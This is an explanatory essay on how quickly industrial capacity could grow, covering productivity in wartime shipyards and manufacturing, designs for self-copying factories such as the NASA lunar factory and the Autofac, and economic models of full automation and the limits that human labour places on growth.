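Economists long treated this as a clear case of learning by doing, in which workers and managers become more efficient with experience. One early study found that labour hours per ship fell by 12 to 24 percent each time a yard doubled the total number of ships it had built. Calship's figures fit this pattern. Going from 1 ship to 336 takes about 8.4 doublings, so its hours per ship fell by roughly 14 percent per doubling.

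Thompson argues that most of this did not come from learning. An influential earlier study had measured a yard's capital by its number of ways, the berths on which shipbuilders assemble hulls. That number hardly changed, so the study credited experience with improvements that may have come from better equipment. At Calship, the first two investments, in early 1941, came to a third of what the government eventually approved. The government later paid for larger cranes, more welding equipment and bigger workshops for assembling parts of ships in advance. Yards with more of this equipment per way also tended to be more productive. Bethlehem-Fairfield was an exception, with the most expensive machinery per way of the seven yards Thompson compares but below-average productivity.

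The big investments at Calship followed new government orders, such as a contract for 109 more ships in January 1942. Thompson takes this as evidence against the idea that managers learned from experience which equipment to buy. He also shows that some of the speed came from lower quality. More than 10 percent of Liberty ships developed fractures, and ships that took fewer labour hours were more likely to crack.

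Thompson's 1997 draft concludes that learning explains almost none of the productivity gain. The published version, Thompson (2001), which has the same title, concludes more cautiously that estimates of learning are sensitive to the new data on capital, and that part of the gain came at the expense of quality. This claim is easier to defend, since Thompson had detailed investment records for only one yard.

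Field goes further and argues that productivity fell in American manufacturing as a whole. He measures total factor productivity, the output a sector gets from a given combination of labour and capital. *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* (Field, 2023) reports that it fell by 1.4 percent a year between 1941 and 1948, and by 3.7 percent a year between 1941 and 1944. It had risen by about 3 percent a year from 1929 to 1941. Field blames sudden changes in what factories made, along with shortages, hoarding and frequent interruptions. His book, *The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization for the Second World War*, also cites the loss of natural rubber supplies and, on the East Coast, of petroleum.

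Field's comparison of 1941 with 1948 avoids the worst problems of wartime prices, but the result depends heavily on his counting government-owned plant as capital even in 1948, when much of the specialised equipment was obsolete. Excluding that plant would reduce the decline from 1.4 percent a year to about 0.5 percent.

The figures for the war years are harder to trust. Ristuccia and Tooze's data imply that output per worker in American metalworking rose by about three quarters between 1939 and 1944. But output is difficult to measure when factories keep switching products. Field gives the example of a plant that switches from B-24 bombers to B-29s, which cost about three times as much on average. Costs fall during each production run, so productivity seems to rise almost constantly. Whether it is higher at the end depends on how many B-24s a B-29 is worth, and no market price could determine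 that. Some official figures also relied partly on assumed productivity growth. By 1944, more than half of the Federal Reserve's index of industrial production was based on hours worked, marked up for the expected growth.

Ilzetzki avoids the price problem by counting aircraft. Between January 1942 and the peak, the number of aircraft produced grew 3.5-fold while hours worked and floor space grew about 2.5-fold, from which he concludes that productivity rose by about 35 percent. Longer shifts can't explain this, because plants ran for fewer hours a week after 1942. Efficient plants may have won more orders, so he isolated the effect of demand by using changes in military strategy, such as a switch from fighters to bombers. A 1 percent increase in demand raised output per hour by about a third of a percent within a year, and the effect was larger in plants that were already stretched.

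Ilzetzki and Field could both be right, because individual production lines can improve quickly once they are running while manufacturing as a whole loses productivity by repeatedly closing old lines and opening new ones. Factories that copied themselves would avoid some of this loss, since they could keep making the same things, but they would still start slowly. Thompson estimates that perhaps half of the productivity growth in the Liberty programme came from getting past the first dozen or so ships, which yards built before their own construction was finished.

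The faster factories multiply, the larger the share of them at this early stage. Suppose the number of factories, including those under construction, doubled every year, and each took 30 months from the start of construction to reach its best pace, as Calship did. At any given time, fewer than one in five would have reached it. Later factories could probably get there sooner if they copied a proven design and took experienced staff from earlier ones, but the earlier factories would lose those staff.

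## How long would a self-copying workshop or factory need?

Published designs for self-copying factories give copying times of five weeks to two years. These estimates are untested, since nobody appears to have built a factory that copies itself from raw materials. The three most useful designs are a lunar factory from a NASA study, a desert colony of robots by the physicists Klaus Lackner and Christopher Wendt, and the Autofac, a workshop in a box that an engineer proposed on the forum LessWrong.

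| Design | Starting size | Energy | Outside supplies | Copying time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar factory (1980) | 100 tonnes | Sunlight, about 1.7 megawatts | Ideally none | 1 year of working time, or 2 calendar years |
| Desert colony (1995) | About a football field | Sunlight | Ideally none | 3–6 months |
| Autofac | 50 kg | 3 kilowatts, at first from the grid | Steel, lubricant, electronics, computing | 5 weeks |

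The Autofac is fastest partly because it leaves the most work to the rest of the economy.

### Machines that copy themselves in theory

People have often argued that no machine could build a copy of itself. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) lists several of these arguments. One is that the machine would need a description of itself, but since the description is part of the machine, it would also need a description of the description, and so on forever.

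The mathematician John von Neumann found a way around this in the 1940s. He imagined a machine in a "sea" of spare parts, with a tape of instructions. The machine follows the tape to build a second machine, then copies the tape and gives the copy to the new machine. It uses the tape once as instructions and once as something to duplicate, so the tape never has to describe itself. Von Neumann later proved that self-copying is possible in a more abstract model, a grid of squares that each take one of 29 states and change in response to their neighbours. He also wanted the copies to inherit changes, according to *From Idea to Reality*, so that later machines could become more complex than earlier ones. (His model of a growing economy is a separate piece of work.)

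Von Neumann's proof gives no copying time, and his first machine is supplied with ready-made parts. In 1956 another mathematician, Edward Moore, proposed "artificial living plants" that would have to make their own parts. They would take materials from air, water and soil, and run on sunlight through a solar battery or a steam engine. Moore wanted to start them on the seashore, where they could easily get chemicals from seawater.

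### A factory on the Moon

The NASA study described the engineering in much more detail. In its main design, a 100-tonne "seed" lands on the Moon and robots spend a year unpacking it into a disc 120 metres across. Paving robots melt the soil into slabs with focused sunlight. Mining robots dig up more soil, and a chemical plant separates the minerals and extracts the useful elements with acid. Other machines cast parts from metal and molten rock, finish them with lasers and assemble them. A canopy of solar cells covers the disc and grows with it.

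The team chose the copying time of one year as a trial value rather than deriving it. It chose the factory's mass of 100 tonnes in much the same way, which was roughly what four Apollo missions could have landed. It then estimated that a factory would need a mass of 63 to 146 tonnes and a power supply of 0.47 to 11.5 megawatts to make 100 tonnes of its own components in a year of working time. Since 100 tonnes falls inside the estimated mass range, the team considered the design tentatively feasible.

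By the same estimates, a factory that makes 100 tonnes a year would copy itself in 7.6 months if it weighed 63 tonnes and 17.5 months if it weighed 146 tonnes. The real uncertainty is probably larger. The fabrication section, the closest thing in the design to a machine shop, could weigh from 137 kg to 20,400 kg. The 63-tonne total also leaves out 3,000 kg that the team listed separately for making electronics.

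These are months of working time. The study's growth table counts two calendar years for each working year, presumably because a solar-powered factory stands idle during the two-week lunar night. Freitas and Gilbreath write that output could reach about a million tonnes a year "in just 10 years", but by their table this would take 20 calendar years. Reaching that output also depends on how the factories cooperate.

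| After 10 working years | Factories | Output (tonnes a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Each factory builds its own copy | 512 | 51,200 |
| All factories build the next copy together | 12,367 | 1,236,700 |

In the second row, two factories finish the next one in half a year, three finish another in a third of a year, and so on. This is the same continuous reinvestment as in the machine-shop example, so a copying time of one year gives a doubling time of 0.693 years. This would be hard to do in practice, because the factories would have to divide up the production of parts and ship them to one site without losing time.

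In the study's second design, a complete factory builds three copies of itself and then switches to making other products. After three generations there would be 40 factories. This design needs tens of gigawatts of power from solar cells covering tens of square kilometres. Later work has moved towards smaller starting systems. A 2024 conference abstract, *Self-Replication Technology for Ubiquitous Space Exploration*, suggests launching a 10-tonne seed that grows to 100 tonnes before it begins to copy itself. This saves on launch costs, but growing tenfold takes 3.3 doublings, so the first copy would arrive much later.

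### A colony of robots in the desert

Lackner and Wendt wanted a system that could grow on ordinary desert soil. Their robots, called auxons, would run on electrified ceramic tracks between solar panels. Some would scrape up soil and carry it to ovens, and others would shape the metals into parts and assemble them. Freitas and Merkle report that the robots would be 10 to 30 cm in size, with about one per ten square metres, and would double in number every three to six months.

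Most ores are far richer in metal than desert soil, which might contain 5 percent iron. Lackner and Wendt accepted this because they expected to have plenty of energy. They designed a cycle that extracts the ten commonest elements in soil and recovers all the chemicals it uses:

1. Hot silicon pulls the oxygen away from iron, magnesium, sodium and potassium, leaving the metals and silicon dioxide.
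2. Carbon pulls the oxygen away from the silicon dioxide, which gives back the silicon and produces carbon monoxide.
3. Hydrogen reacts with the carbon monoxide to give back the carbon and produce water.
4. Electricity splits the water, which gives back the hydrogen.

Carbon also extracts the aluminium. These reactions need temperatures of up to 2,300°C. Lackner and Wendt admitted that hydrogen would very likely leak at 1,800°C, and Freitas and Merkle add that it could explode in air. Other designers, including the NASA team, have preferred acid. But industry has tried parts of the hot process. Bass, in *Robot, Build Thyself*, mentions a pilot plant in which Reynolds Metals made aluminium with carbon, which worked but cost too much.

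Bass overstates the design's closure by calling it complete. The chemical cycle replaces its own chemicals, but Lackner and Wendt did not list what the robots, ovens and chip-making equipment would contain, so nobody can check whether ten elements are enough. They wanted to show that the idea was not impossible rather than draw up blueprints. They looked for a fundamental obstacle and found none, which is encouraging but weak evidence from two physicists working in their spare time. They estimated that developing the system would cost between $1 billion and $100 billion.

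The magazine account also contains a mistake about the colony's growth. In it, a colony the size of a football field doubles every six months and covers North America in ten years. Ten years allows 20 doublings, which would turn a field of 5,000 square metres into about 5,000 square kilometres. The continent is about 5,000 times larger than that, so covering it would take 32 doublings, or 16 years. To cover it in ten years, the colony would have to double in just under four months, which is still within the range that Freitas and Merkle report.

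These doubling times are limited by how fast the colony's panels can gather the energy to build more of it. Bass gives daytime sunlight as 300 to 1,000 watts per square metre. If the sun shines half the time and the cells are 15 percent efficient, a square metre of panel collects roughly 100 to 330 kilowatt-hours in six months. That energy has to produce another square metre of panel and its share of the tracks, ovens and robots. The lunar factory, running at 1.7 megawatts, would use about 150 kilowatt-hours for every kilogram it makes. At that rate the colony could make only 0.7 to 2.2 kg of new equipment per square metre of panel in six months. With the NASA team's lowest power estimate, it could make 2 to 8 kg. A six-month doubling therefore requires very light equipment or much more efficient processes, and a three-month doubling would have to work with half as much energy.

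### A workshop that fits in a box

The Autofac begins with an ordinary machine shop. *It's time for a self-reproducing machine*, the post that proposes it, estimates that one machinist would need about a year to build a second shop. The estimate subtracts the cost of the steel in the machines from their total cost and treats the rest as labour. A professional machinist thought the result was reasonable.

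The author thinks this is an overestimate, because the price of a machine also covers transport, marketing and profit. It could just as easily be an underestimate. Manufacturers build machine tools with large specialised equipment, so the price reflects far fewer hours of work than a lone machinist would need. The author concedes that the estimate would also be too low if some very productive machine is missing from the list.

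A full-size shop of this kind would weigh about 6,250 kg and fill 125 cubic metres. The Autofac is a one-fifth scale version, which makes it 125 times lighter, or 50 kg in a box one metre across. It holds a small two-armed robot, a computer-controlled mill and lathe, a grinder, an oven, and attachments for making ball bearings and winding motors. An AI system in a distant data centre would run it and ask people for help when it got stuck.

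The post gets from one year to five weeks in three steps:

- The Autofac works day and night, while a machinist works about 40 of the 168 hours in a week. This divides the time by four.
- The robot is clumsier than a person, which doubles the time.
- The machines are one fifth of the normal size, which divides the time by five.

The result is 1/4 × 2 × 1/5, or a tenth of a year. Without the last step, a full-size shop would copy itself in six months, close to the 4.6 to 6.6 months that wartime toolmakers would have needed to double their machines if they owned a tenth of the national stock. The match is weak evidence because the one-tenth share was only an assumption, but it suggests that the first two steps are not wildly optimistic.

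The third step makes the biggest difference and is easier to doubt. The argument is that a small machine does the same job faster if its cutting tool moves through the metal at the same speed. A part at one-fifth scale has 1/125 of the volume, so the machine has 1/125 as much metal to remove. Each cut is one fifth as deep and one fifth as wide, so the tool removes metal at 1/25 of the full-size rate and finishes in one fifth of the time.

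The geometry is sound, but the small machine removes 1/25 as much metal per minute with only 1/125 of the weight, so each kilogram has to deliver five times as much cutting power. The author admits that electric motors can't shrink in proportion, so they take up more of the machine as everything else gets smaller. The author also admits that a small oven loses heat faster because it has more surface for its volume. The author considers both problems minor because the box has room for slightly larger motors and a slightly larger oven.

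Other problems could matter more. A part at one fifth of the scale needs tolerances five times finer. The machine's frame bends less because it is smaller, but its cutting edges don't become five times sharper. The AI system also takes as long to work out why a drill has broken as it would in a full-size shop, and a person takes as long to answer its questions. The table shows how much the copying time depends on the share of the work that does not speed up.

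| Share of work that does not speed up | Copying time (weeks) |
|---|---|
| None | 5 |
| 10% | 7 |
| 25% | 10 |
| 50% | 16 |
| All of it | 26 |

Even if the smaller scale sped up only half the work, the Autofac would copy itself in under four months. It needs roughly 50 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of new machine, a third of what the lunar factory needs, largely because it uses steel that others have already smelted.

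The author would eventually give the Autofacs their own steel mill, which removes much of the advantage of being small. Small batches of molten steel cool too quickly, and the author guesses that the smallest practical batch might be a cubic metre. A mill of that size could supply 15,000 Autofacs, weighing 750 tonnes in total. Autofacs would also have to build larger versions of themselves, which would work more slowly, before they could make the mill's parts.

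### Why the last few percent matter

All three designs become much easier if they can import a few parts that are hard to make, such as chips and bearings. Designers call these "vitamins", because the system needs them in small amounts and cannot make them. Freitas and Gilbreath summarise early studies of manufacturing in space, which concluded that a lunar plant could make 90 to 96 percent of what it needed and import the rest.

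Even a small import requirement can eventually limit growth. Suppose a 100-tonne factory copies itself once a year, making 95 percent of each copy's mass and importing the other 5 tonnes as "vitamins". In the tenth year, 512 factories would need 2,560 tonnes of vitamins to copy themselves. If suppliers could provide 1,000 tonnes in the first year and increase that by 5 percent a year, they could provide only about 1,550 tonnes in the tenth. That would be enough for 310 copies, and the number of new copies would then grow by only 5 percent a year.

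Better closure postpones the shortage but doesn't prevent it. If each factory made 99 percent of its own mass, it would need only 1 tonne of vitamins, four fifths less than before, and the shortage would begin in the twelfth year instead of the tenth, just two doublings later. Growth can continue at the same pace only if the supply of vitamins doubles as fast as the number of factories, or if the factories become able to make the vitamins themselves.

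The Autofac would run into this very quickly. Its inputs by weight are 92 percent steel, 6 percent lubricant and cutting fluid, and 2 percent everything else, including electronics. The author imagines putting one on Baffin Island in the Canadian Arctic and having a billion of them three years later, once they make their own steel and electricity. Each would still need a "starter pack" of about a kilogram. Because the number doubles every five weeks, suppliers would have to deliver half a billion starter packs in the last five weeks alone. The pack also seems to leave out the lubricant, another 3.6 kg per copy.

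Why not make everything inside the system? For raw materials, the difficulty is that some useful elements are very rare in ordinary soil. The NASA team measured this by the mass of soil a factory must process for each kilogram of new factory. For a single element, this is

soil needed = share of the element in the factory ÷ (share in the soil × fraction recovered)

Lunar soil is 6.8 percent aluminium, and the team assumed that the chemical plant would recover 93 percent of each element. A factory that is 20 percent aluminium would therefore need 0.2 / (0.068 × 0.93), or about 3 kg of soil per kilogram of factory, to supply that metal. Copper makes up only 14.4 parts per million of the soil, so a factory with just 1 percent copper would need about 750 kg of soil per kilogram.

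Designers can reduce the amount of soil a factory must process by using fewer elements. The lunar factory, which would use aluminium wire with insulation spun from rock, needs only 18 elements and could get all of them from 45 kg of soil per kilogram of factory. A factory with the same mix of 84 elements as American industry in the 1970s would need 2,984 kg. For either factory, the first 90 percent of the material takes no more than 14 kg of soil, so the team suggested that importing the last 5 to 10 percent might be cheaper than making it.

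A similar problem is that the system must be able to make every part it contains. *More Recent Developments* reports that the computer scientist Michael Arbib called this the "fixed point problem of components." Adding a machine to make a missing part also adds that machine's own parts, some of which may need further machines. Starting from 100 kinds of part, if every 100 kinds require 50 new ones, those 50 require 25 more and the list ends at about 200, but if every 100 require another 100, the list never ends. *Are self replicating machines feasible* points out that the system must also make its own cutting bits and other tools.

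A whole industrial economy can make all its own machines, but nobody knows the smallest system that could do so. Freitas and Gilbreath say so themselves, and it is probably the largest gap in these estimates. If that system needs a full chip industry, a copying time for a 100-tonne factory or a 50 kg box would not apply to it.

### What engineers have built

According to Sipper's *Go Forth*, the geneticist Lionel Penrose and his son Roger made small plywood assemblies in the 1950s that could copy themselves in a basic way. Like von Neumann's machine, these assemblies needed someone else to supply the parts. Freitas and Zachary (1981) mention other physical machines that copied themselves, but say that they worked only in highly specialised environments.

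The NASA team proposed four phases for testing something more useful:

- **Phase A:** a robot assembles a copy of itself from finished parts, and the copy then assembles another.
- **Phase B:** the robot also assembles other products.
- **Phase C:** it makes the parts itself, starting from metal bars, sheets and ingots.
- **Phase D:** it starts from soil and ore.

The team expected each of the last two phases to be much harder than what came before. *Self-replicating systems*, a 1980 engineering report that was the basis for the study's second design, set out a 20-year programme of development and demonstration.

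Real factories have come closest to the first two phases. In 1981 the Japanese company Fanuc opened a plant where robots made other robots, with no people present for one or two shifts out of three. Freitas and Merkle report that it lost money and eventually closed, but that Fanuc tried again in 1998. In the newer plant, a two-armed robot with a camera and force sensors assembles smaller robots, while another section assembles the large ones. Freitas and Merkle count these robots as self-replicating if someone supplies the parts.

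Machine shops can do some of the work of phase C. Mazak runs automated lines of its own machines, which cut components for the same kinds of machine. One firm in Leicester had an operator set up its machine tools, then left them running unattended from the evening until seven in the morning. But these shops still buy their metal and electronics.

A factory that still uses human operators could come closer to copying itself. The company SciNet designed a $3.2 million assembly plant to produce up to 1,872 small factories a year, each housed in a shipping container. These included factories for machine tools, ball bearings, electrical generators and cutting tools. Freitas and Merkle think that enough of them might be able to build another assembly plant, though they found no evidence that anyone had checked.

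Progress towards phase D has been slow. In 1995 Raj Reddy, who led the robotics institute at Carnegie Mellon University, thought that "95% self-replicating systems" would be technologically feasible in twenty years. No such system seems to have appeared by 2015 or since. A later volunteer project to update the lunar factory aimed for 99 percent by weight. Its technical leader, quoted by Freitas and Merkle, said the battle over the remaining 1 percent would begin after that. Alex Ellery, who works on self-copying lunar machines at Carleton University, also hopes to make most of the parts eventually. Space Settlement Progress' *Self-replicating "living" machines for lunar settlement* reports that the circuits, motors and sensors might at first have to come from Earth.

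The factories that do run unattended depend on people in less visible ways. When Freitas and Merkle surveyed them in 2004, workers still did most of the wiring and sensor fitting in electromechanical products, along with maintenance and troubleshooting. Engineers also had to develop and debug most robotic assembly lines for one particular product. A factory that copied itself would need people or machines to do all of that work again for the copy.

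## Why does the human workforce limit industrial growth?

The human workforce takes decades to double, and each additional machine adds less to output when there are too few people to run them all. Few economists dispute this, but they disagree about whether machines will ever take over all of the work, how soon that might happen, and how much it would matter if people still had to do the last few percent.

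### People multiply more slowly than machines

The world's working-age population is growing by about 1 percent a year. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) assumes the same rate in its model of future growth. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) puts the maximum rate of population growth at around 3 percent a year. Some countries, such as the Gulf states, have expanded their workforces faster by admitting foreign workers, but the whole world can't do this.

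| | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Workforce growing 1 percent a year | 69 years |
| Workforce growing 3 percent a year | 23 years |
| American machine tools in use, 1940–44 | 6.6 years |
| Machine shop that reinvests all its net output | 1.4 years |
| Desert robot colony (untested design) | 3–6 months |

Even the wartime stock of machine tools grew more than three times as fast as the fastest-growing population.

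A child born today will not start work for about two decades, and in that time the machine shop in the table would expand 22,000-fold if it could keep growing that long. Employers can train adults much faster, as the war plants did, but training does not increase the number of adults. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a summary of Erdil and Besiroglu's review, describes labour as probably the only key input that an economy can't readily expand as it grows.

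### What extra machines add to output

Economists often describe production with a formula such as

output = K^0.4 × L^0.6

where K is capital and L is labour. Doubling both inputs doubles output, because 2^0.4 × 2^0.6 = 2. Doubling only the capital multiplies output by 2^0.4, or about 1.32. A machinist with a second lathe can get more done, but not twice as much, and a tenth lathe would mostly stand idle.

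| Times capital has doubled | Capital | Output, labour fixed | Output per unit of capital, labour fixed | Output if machines also supply the labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.32 | 0.66 | 2 |
| 5 | 32 | 4 | 1/8 | 32 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 16 | 1/64 | 1,024 |

If labour stays fixed, ten doublings of capital raise output only 16-fold, so each machine produces 1/64 as much as at the start. If machines also do the workers' jobs, labour grows with capital, and output doubles each time capital does.

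Falling output per machine also slows the growth of capital, since there is less output to reinvest. The machine shop from the first section made new tools worth 65 percent of its equipment each year and lost 15 percent to wear. If it followed the formula above and never hired anyone, its equipment would double in 1.9 years, again in another 3.6, and a third time after another 9.7. It would never double a fourth time, because at about 11.5 times its original equipment, the shop would need its entire output to replace what wore out.

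The limit on growth comes from the assumption that machines cannot replace the workers. The exponent of 0.4 only determines how quickly returns diminish. If machines took over half of labour's contribution, the exponent on capital would rise to 0.7, and ten doublings of capital would raise output 128-fold. With an exponent of 0.95, output would rise 724-fold. The shop would still stop growing in both cases, but much later.

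Rich countries have kept growing because technology keeps making each worker more productive. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) puts this improvement at about 2 percent a year since the Industrial Revolution. With population growth of 1 percent, the effective workforce grows by 3 percent a year and doubles in 23 years. Capital can keep growing at that rate without a shortage of workers to use it, but it can't grow much faster for long.

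### The case that full automation removes the limit

*Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, a 2001 paper by the economist Robin Hanson, was an early attempt to calculate what would happen if machines supplied the labour. This is not the Hanson who wrote about Mazak's factories. His model has human labour, computers and all other capital, including people's training. At first computers are too expensive to replace workers. Once they are cheap enough, it becomes profitable to build machines that can do any job, and the supply of labour then grows as fast as the economy can pay for it.

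Hanson assumes that general technology improves by 1 percent a year, that the population grows by 1.5 percent, and that the price of computers halves every two years, a continuous rate of 34.7 percent a year. He gives human labour a weight of 0.25 in production, computers 0.02 and other capital 0.50. The yearly growth rates, in percent, are then:

- Before machines replace workers: (1 + 0.25 × 1.5 + 0.02 × 34.7) ÷ (1 − 0.50 − 0.02) = 4.3
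- Afterwards: (1 + 0.27 × 34.7) ÷ (1 − 0.50 − 0.27) = 45

In the second line, labour's weight of 0.25 shifts to computers, and the economy's doubling time falls from 16 years to 18 months. If customers still want some services from people, so that human labour keeps a weight of 0.05, the doubling time is 27 months.

Most of this acceleration comes from the falling price of computers. If that price stayed constant, Hanson's formula would give growth of 2.9 percent before machines replaced workers and 4.3 percent afterwards. The price of a robot's arms and motors probably won't halve every two years, so 18 months is an unreliable estimate for an economy of factories. Hanson also ignores wear and assumes new machines start work immediately.

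His other assumptions are cautious. The weights add up to only 0.77, so doubling every input raises output by about 70 percent. He chose these diminishing returns to keep growth steady, and he assumes technology improves at a fixed rate. When he instead lets technology improve with production experience, reducing labour's weight from 0.25 to 0.241 cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. The model is therefore of little use for estimating exact growth rates.

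Trammell and Korinek review the later theory and reach a more general conclusion. In the simplest case, where machines can do everything that people do,

output = A × K + B × L

Once production is automated, output from machines no longer depends on the number of workers, so the economy can grow exponentially even if technology never improves. If the number of machines that one machine can build in a year also rises, growth keeps accelerating. Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating production would be enough for a dramatic acceleration, whereas automating research alone might not be.

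They also describe a case that fits machine tools well, in which machines can make more machines without help but shops, hospitals and restaurants still need people. With the exponent of 0.4 used above, capital growing by 50 percent a year would raise the output of consumer goods and services by 20 percent a year. This depends on consumer industries being able to replace some labour with extra machines. If they can't do so easily enough, what Lowe calls primary equipment would grow explosively, but a shortage of workers to staff the secondary equipment would continue to limit consumption.

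Erdil and Besiroglu ask what would bring about "explosive growth", which they define as world output growing by more than 30 percent in a year. They give three arguments that it could happen:

- AI systems could do research, so a larger economy would also improve its technology faster. Doubling all inputs would then more than double output.
- The number of AI workers could grow very quickly even if technology stood still.
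- Automating many tasks within a few years could cause a temporary surge, even if people still did some of the work.

For the second argument, they calculate that growth passes 30 percent a year if

cost of one AI worker ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

where s is the share of output that the economy invests. Comparing computer prices with a rough estimate of how much computation a human brain does, they get about $15,000 per worker. The economy would then have to invest about 20 percent of its output, which is historically ordinary for Western countries.

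That $15,000 pays for computing and electricity but not a robot body. If a body added another $50,000, the economy would have to invest about 56 percent of its output. The calculation also treats wear as negligible. It is therefore more convincing for office work than for factories.

After considering nine counterarguments, Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. They think the strongest objections include that regulation could slow AI down, that automation could take a century or more, and that AI systems might be too unreliable to work without human supervision. On the last point, Epoch AI writes in its summary that if 25 percent of tasks could not be automated, and other tasks could not easily replace them, this could plausibly prevent explosive growth.

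### The case that a few human tasks would hold growth back

Jones and Tonetti argue that we should expect this difficulty. They divide production into tasks and call the ones that improve most slowly "weak links". A shipyard whose robots weld instantly can still build ships only as fast as its fitters work. Aghion, Jones and Jones had earlier described growth as limited by what is essential but hard to improve.

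The size of the effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. In the formula with K^0.4 and L^0.6, the elasticity between capital and labour is 1. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 for the elasticity between tasks. If machines could do some of the tasks without limit and nothing else changed, output would rise by a factor of

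(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

where s is those tasks' share of today's costs and σ is the elasticity. The table applies this formula to different shares.

| Share of costs automated without limit | Rise in output, σ = 0.3 | Rise in output, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 1.2-fold | 1.5-fold |
| 90% | 2.7-fold | 10-fold |
| 95% | 3.6-fold | 20-fold |
| 99% | 7.2-fold | 100-fold |
| 100% | No limit | No limit |

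The first row roughly represents automating all work that people do at a computer. With an elasticity of 0.3, even infinitely productive machines would raise output by less than a fifth. The last few percent of tasks matter most, as do the last few percent of parts in a self-copying factory.

Jones and Tonetti then let automation advance over time, with new technology speeding up further automation. If automation follows past patterns, growth accelerates very slowly. In their January 2026 version, output per person is 4 percent higher in 2040 than it would be with constant growth, and 19 percent higher in 2060. Their March version lowers these gains to about 3 and 13 percent. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026), a set of slides from May, shows gains of 4 and 15 percent, apparently for the same years. These gains come on top of ordinary growth of about 2 percent a year, which alone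 would more than double incomes over 40 years.

History gives this view considerable support. American income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for roughly 150 years, while electricity, engines and computers spread. According to Jones, a phone now contains about 100 million times as many transistors as a device of the early 1970s, yet computing still earns only a few percent of national income. He also notes that self-driving cars are taking more than twenty years to spread after succeeding in a 2005 competition.

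Jones and Tonetti estimate that 87 percent of American productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened if businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950. Even so, this automation did not make growth accelerate.

The forecasts are less certain than this history. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT how quickly firms had automated tasks, a measurement they call "heroic". By their March estimates, machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers in American business. If the true pace of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, that minimum falls to 0.1 points. Their forecasts depend on this gap because it determines how soon machines become cheap enough to take over the next task.

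In an alternative scenario, automation speeds up because machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Economic growth then exceeds 6 percent a year by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite in the model before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Growth in this scenario starts at 4.2 percent a year, about twice the actual rate, so the scenario is best read as an illustration of how quickly automation could raise incomes.

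Acemoglu (2024) expects even less in the near term. Jones and Tonetti report his estimate that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade, or about 1 percent in total. Aghion and Bunel questioned some of his choices and estimated 0.7 points a year. Both estimates cover AI's effects over only the next ten years, so they are weak evidence about factories that can build more factories.

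### Would the automation be complete?

In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth explodes once machines can do every task. If 3 percent of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, assumed to be 0.5 percent a year. If automation follows past patterns, the two cases look almost identical for the next 75 years, so low growth over the coming decades would be poor evidence against a later explosion.

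Hanson's model also leaves a small part of the work to people, yet its economy doubles every 27 months. The difference arises because Hanson uses an elasticity of 1, which means enough extra machines can always compensate for a shortage of people, while at an elasticity of 0.3 they can't always do so.

Past evidence favours the lower figure. Trammell and Korinek say that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is at most 1 today, and Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5. But these figures are based on machines that could not do most of the workers' jobs, so they are weak evidence of how an economy would respond to machines that could.

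Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes the disagreement between the two groups mainly to weak links. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) attributes it to different expectations about robots. Bayesian Investor expects robots to match a typical human at general physical labour by around 2030, and growth to reach at least 30 percent a year by 2040. On this view, the elasticity hardly matters once people no longer perform any of the weak links. The logic is sound, but the 2030 date is based largely on AI's progress at mental tasks and the assumption that physical tasks will follow. Bayesian Investor also expects Jones and Tonetti's model to give similar growth rates under these assumptions, but does not report testing this.

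Trammell and Korinek give another reason to expect complete automation eventually. Suppose robots that can do any job are possible but too expensive. As long as wages keep rising and the price of robots does not, robots will at some point become cheaper than workers. This may take a long time, and the argument fails if machines can never do some jobs or if customers insist on a human worker.

How much the human workforce limits industrial growth depends on which jobs still need people. Jones and Tonetti list several jobs that people may keep for decades, including caring for a patient with dementia, teaching kindergarten and playing professional sports. A machine-tool factory needs none of these. Another of their examples, rewiring a renovated building, is closer to the work of building factories, and a shortage of electricians could delay every new plant.

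National income could grow slowly while the number of machines grows very rapidly. Transistors are a precedent, since they increased 100-million-fold over about fifty years, doubling roughly every two years, while the economy kept growing at its usual pace. The precedent is imperfect because manufacturers made transistors smaller, which they cannot do to the same extent with lathes. The forecasts by Jones and Tonetti are mainly about total income, so they don't rule out an industrial explosion in the sectors that make capital goods. Such an explosion would require machines to do all the work in those sectors, from mining and smelting to installation and repair.

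Even with complete automation, natural resources could still limit growth, because their supply doesn't grow with the economy. Trammell and Korinek note that natural resources currently earn less than 5 percent of income. In a model where land keeps a 5 percent share, technology improving by 1 percent a year would support growth of about 1.5 percent a year before full automation and 20 percent afterwards. But if machines could not replace scarce resources as easily as this model assumes, the resources' share of income would rise and growth would eventually stop.

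Growth would also depend on A, the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. Economic theory doesn't determine A, because A depends on what robots and factories cost and how much they produce.

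## How soon would a robot or factory repay its own cost?

The simplest way to estimate how fast machines could build more machines is to divide a machine's cost by the value of what it produces in a year. At today's prices, a robot that could do a factory worker's job would repay its cost in three to five months, and the average American factory would take about two years. The number of robots would probably take more than a few months to double, because someone also has to build the factories that make them.

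### Shulman's argument

In the 2023 interview with Patel, Shulman asked how long a set of computers, robots, factories and supporting equipment would need to produce an equal quantity of new ones. He began with advanced AI chips, which cost tens of thousands of dollars each at the time. Skilled workers in rich countries can earn $100 an hour, so a chip that did such a worker's job around the clock would earn $16,800 a week and pay for itself within a few weeks.

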